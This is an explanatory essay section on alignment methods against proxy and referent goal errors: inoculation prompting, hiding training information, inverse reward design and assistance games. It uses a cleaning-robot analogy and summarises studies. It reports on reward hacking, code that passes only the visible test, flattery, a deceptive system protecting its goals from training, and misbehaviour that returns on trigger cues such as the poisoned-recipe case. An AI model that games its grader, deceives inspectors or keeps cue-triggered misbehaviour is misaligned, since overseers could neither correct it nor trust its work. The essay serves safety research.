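If a system follows its grader, a better reward changes the standard it follows but not the fact that it follows the grader. The practical gain could still be large. Redwood Research expects such a system to adapt to a new reward after very few examples, because it only has to revise its beliefs about what gets rewarded. If it trusts what developers write about the reward, describing the new reward in the prompt might be enough. This information wouldn't help a robot that wants bare floors, which would need new training in many rooms.

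Højmark and colleagues point out that even with a perfect grader, a model could go wrong where its work isn't graded or grading doesn't influence its behavior. Improving the reward therefore helps most with work that someone can check.

### Keeping information from the system

A pointer can only refer to something in the system's world model. If a system has no idea that a grader exists, it can't aim to please or deceive one. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest that programmers might limit a system's access to information about its training objective.

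They doubt how far an AI system can be kept ignorant of its own situation. For example, data on current AI methods would help an agent forecast the share prices of technology companies, but could also reveal its situation to it. A more advanced system might work out the rest by asking why it is given its tasks, or by noticing how well suited it is to a particular purpose. Language models are even harder to keep ignorant, and Anthropic's more realistic training prompts reduced their grader awareness only modestly.

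Hiding information about people from an agent protects against referent errors but makes proxy errors more likely. The correct pointer, "do what the owner wants", requires information about people just as the wrong one does. An agent with no information about anyone's wishes can only have a fixed goal, and that goal may be a proxy, as it was for the CoinRun agent, which received only pixels as input. No experiment has yet compared the two risks directly.

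### Asking for the bad behaviour

A flawed reward does damage by conflicting with the instructions. The owner's robot lost 40 points in the rug rooms because she wanted something that the app didn't reward. *Inoculation prompting* removes the conflict by changing the instructions. During training, the developers ask for the behaviour that the flawed reward favours, and after training they stop asking for it.

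In the robot's case, the company would tell it during those 100 sessions that only the visible floor matters today. A robot that does as it's told then leaves the rug alone and earns 10 points, the same as a robot that follows the score. This removes the pressure towards the wrong referent, but a robot that already followed the score would go on following it, because nothing pushes it the other way.

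Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the idea on language models in four settings. The clearest proxy case used restaurant reviews. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always had a score of 3 or 4 out of 4, and all others had 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed this pattern, so a model that had learned to rely on it did badly. When the training prompts stated that reviews mentioning ambiance have higher scores, the model relied on the pattern much less, and the best prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy. Prompts that named the wrong feature, such as food or shoe size, did much worse.

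In a second setting, a small model learned to program from examples of cheating, all of them code that passed the one visible test and nothing else. With two of the four inoculation prompts, it wrote correct programs more often after the training than before, apparently because it had learned the skills in the examples without the cheating. In the other settings, inoculation reduced flattery and abusive language.

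The method can be sensitive to the prompt's wording. Telling the model to "behave as if" a user's answer were correct reduced flattery, while "respond as if" worked much less well. Prompts that brought out more of the bad behaviour before training usually gave better protection, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases. In the fifth, the starting model didn't follow the prompts, so the comparison was useless. Longer training may also weaken the protection. Developers also have to know the bad behaviour in advance to ask for it, and a tester who has to guess a proxy faces the same difficulty.

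*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moves the inoculation into an extra stage of training before the fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on risky advice, one inoculated model gave misaligned answers at a rate of 0.21 on similar questions, compared with 0.49 for a comparable model without inoculation. On different kinds of question, the rates were 0.17 and 0.41. Models whose extra stage had dealt with other forms of misbehaviour also improved, so the developers didn't have to predict the exact problem. But the inoculated models still gave many misaligned answers, and ordinary inoculation prompting did better on similar questions.

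A more serious limitation is that the model may keep the bad behaviour and show it only when certain prompts trigger it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied models that learn one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, and then misbehave in unrelated conversations. Inoculation stopped this on the standard test questions, but the misbehaviour returned when the prompt resembled the inoculation prompt, even if it was similar only in form and had the opposite meaning. Training on the model's own answers or on written-out reasoning reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) treats the inoculation phrase as a learned trigger and tries to remove its effect by training the model to answer as usual when the phrase is present.

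Adding separating cases to training may only teach a model where to apply the wrong goal. In the same study, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were poisoned fish dishes and the rest harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The harmless recipes had taught the model where to show the bad tendency without removing it. By analogy, a robot that trains on plant pots in kitchens might learn to leave soil alone only in kitchens.

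Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in its production training, according to Dubiński and colleagues, who cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues. That training is the most realistic setting in which anyone has tried these methods. Wichers and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples, and Dubiński and colleagues could only approximate Anthropic's reinforcement learning with their own fine-tuning. The MacDiarmid study also found a model whose misalignment depended on context after further training on human feedback.

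Redwood Research regards inoculation as promising but sees two gaps. First, a model that trains only on inoculated prompts must generalise to ordinary ones, so the essay proposes mixing in a smaller amount of training without inoculation, on tasks where developers trust the grading. Second, developers inoculate a model to protect its willingness to follow instructions from a bad reward. This makes the idea of protecting one's goals from training very prominent, and the model might apply it to its own goals. Inoculation could then remove a referent error but produce a deceptive system.

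### Leaving the target open

The methods so far try to give a system the right goal. A different approach is to have it treat its goal as unsettled. *Inverse reward design*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, takes the reward that designers wrote as evidence about what they want, and no more than that. In words:

```
P(true goal | written reward, training rooms)
   ∝ P(written reward | true goal, training rooms) × P(true goal)
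```

P stands for probability, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose a company rewards a robot for dust in the bag and has only ever pictured rooms without plants. A company that wanted clean rooms could have written that reward, and so could a company that wanted dust, so the robot gives each possibility a probability of one half. Then it meets a potted plant. With the earlier figures (200 g and 20 points cleaner from the floor, 1,000 g and 40 points dirtier from the pot), and with the best plan counted as 1 under each possible goal, the plans are worth:

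| Plan | If the company wants dust | If it wants clean rooms | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Pot | 1 | −2 | −0.5 |

The robot chooses the floor, and would choose the pot only if it were more than about 79% sure that the company wanted dust. The result depends on the scale used to compare dust with cleanliness. Still, the robot avoids the classic proxy failure without having trained with a plant.

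The method guards against proxies only if the system already has a correct pointer, meaning that it cares about what the company wants. Engineers can build that pointer into a planning program by hand, but a network that learns from reward would have to acquire it in training, which could give the network the wrong referent instead.

*Assistance games* extend the idea to a person and a machine assistant working together. Both have the same reward function, but only the person knows it, so the assistant has to infer it from the person's actions. *AssistanceZero* (2025) contrasts this with training on human ratings, which rewards answers that look good immediately and so discourages clarifying questions. In an assistance game, the assistant's score depends on the true goal rather than on feedback, which removes a reason to deceive. *AssistanceZero* also shows that reinforcement learning can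 solve complex assistance games.

In an assistance game, the score can depend on the true goal because the game's designers know what it is. Outside the game they don't, so the assistant has to infer people's wishes using a model of how people act on them. If that model is wrong, the assistant may serve wishes people don't have. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) objects that assistance games make strong assumptions about human rationality. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that the assistant is uncertain only about which utility function a person has, not about whether the person has one. If some human values can't be compared on a single scale, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin held, no such function exists. The paper grants that such an assistant would still defer to human correction, unlike a system with a fixed target.

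A more modest version leaves out human psychology. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), reward models that give a single number let a system exploit cases where they are confident but wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting* accepts that the reward is imperfect and treats uncertainty as a sign that it may be wrong. That could discourage a robot from exploiting a reward where the estimate is uncertain. It can't help when the estimate is certain but wrong, as it could be for a reward based on a camera that has never seen beneath a rug.

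### The methods compared

| Method | Against a proxy error | Against a referent error | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separating cases, including minimax regret | Strong, if the cases exist and the reward is right | Removes referents that come apart from the reward, but never the reward itself | Small game worlds, proxies only |
| Reward for how the system decides | Possible in principle | Possible in principle | Arguments |
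| Limiting optimisation | Limits the harm, keeps the goal | Helps if the reward is flawed, hurts if corrections are rare | Language models with flawed rewards |
| Better rewards | Stops the reward from favouring proxies | Improves what a grader-follower does, keeps the pointer | Counselling and writing models |
| Hiding information | Makes it more likely | Removes the wrong referent along with the right one | Arguments |
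| Inoculation prompting | Works if developers can describe the proxy | Removes the pressure, doesn't reverse it | Fine-tuned language models, with relapses on cue |
| Uncertainty about the target | Strong, if the system cares about the right people | Depends on a correct pointer | Games with known goals |

### One strategy or two

The best argument for using a single strategy against both errors is that training responds to lost reward, whatever kind of goal a system has. A robot that follows the app has a referent error, and an honest inspector who visits often enough can train it away. A deceptive robot that wants dust has a proxy error, and no inspector can correct it while it believes that training continues. So whether training can correct a goal doesn't depend on which of the two errors it involves. To prevent either error, a developer should search widely for situations in which the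 system falls short and reward it there according to the best judgement available. Minimax regret automates the search and doesn't require anyone to diagnose the error first. Training can't correct goals that never lose reward, so for those the developer needs tools that look inside the system, whichever error it has.

The best argument for two strategies is that "search widely" and "judge well" address different errors, and choosing the wrong one can do harm. To prevent the dust-seeker's error, the company needs to train in more kinds of room, and it can keep the old camera. For the score-follower, adding rooms with the old camera makes the error worse, as the rugs did, so the company needs a judge whose mistakes differ from the camera's. Keeping a system ignorant of its grader prevents proxy errors but makes referent errors more likely. The repairs also differ, since a system that follows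 its grader might change its behavior overnight if told truthfully what graders now reward, whereas a robot that wants bare floors has to be retrained.

Mistaking one error for the other can also make a company falsely confident. If it adds rooms with rugs and an inspector and sees the problem disappear, it may conclude that the robot has learned to care about hidden dirt, when the robot has only learned about inspectors.
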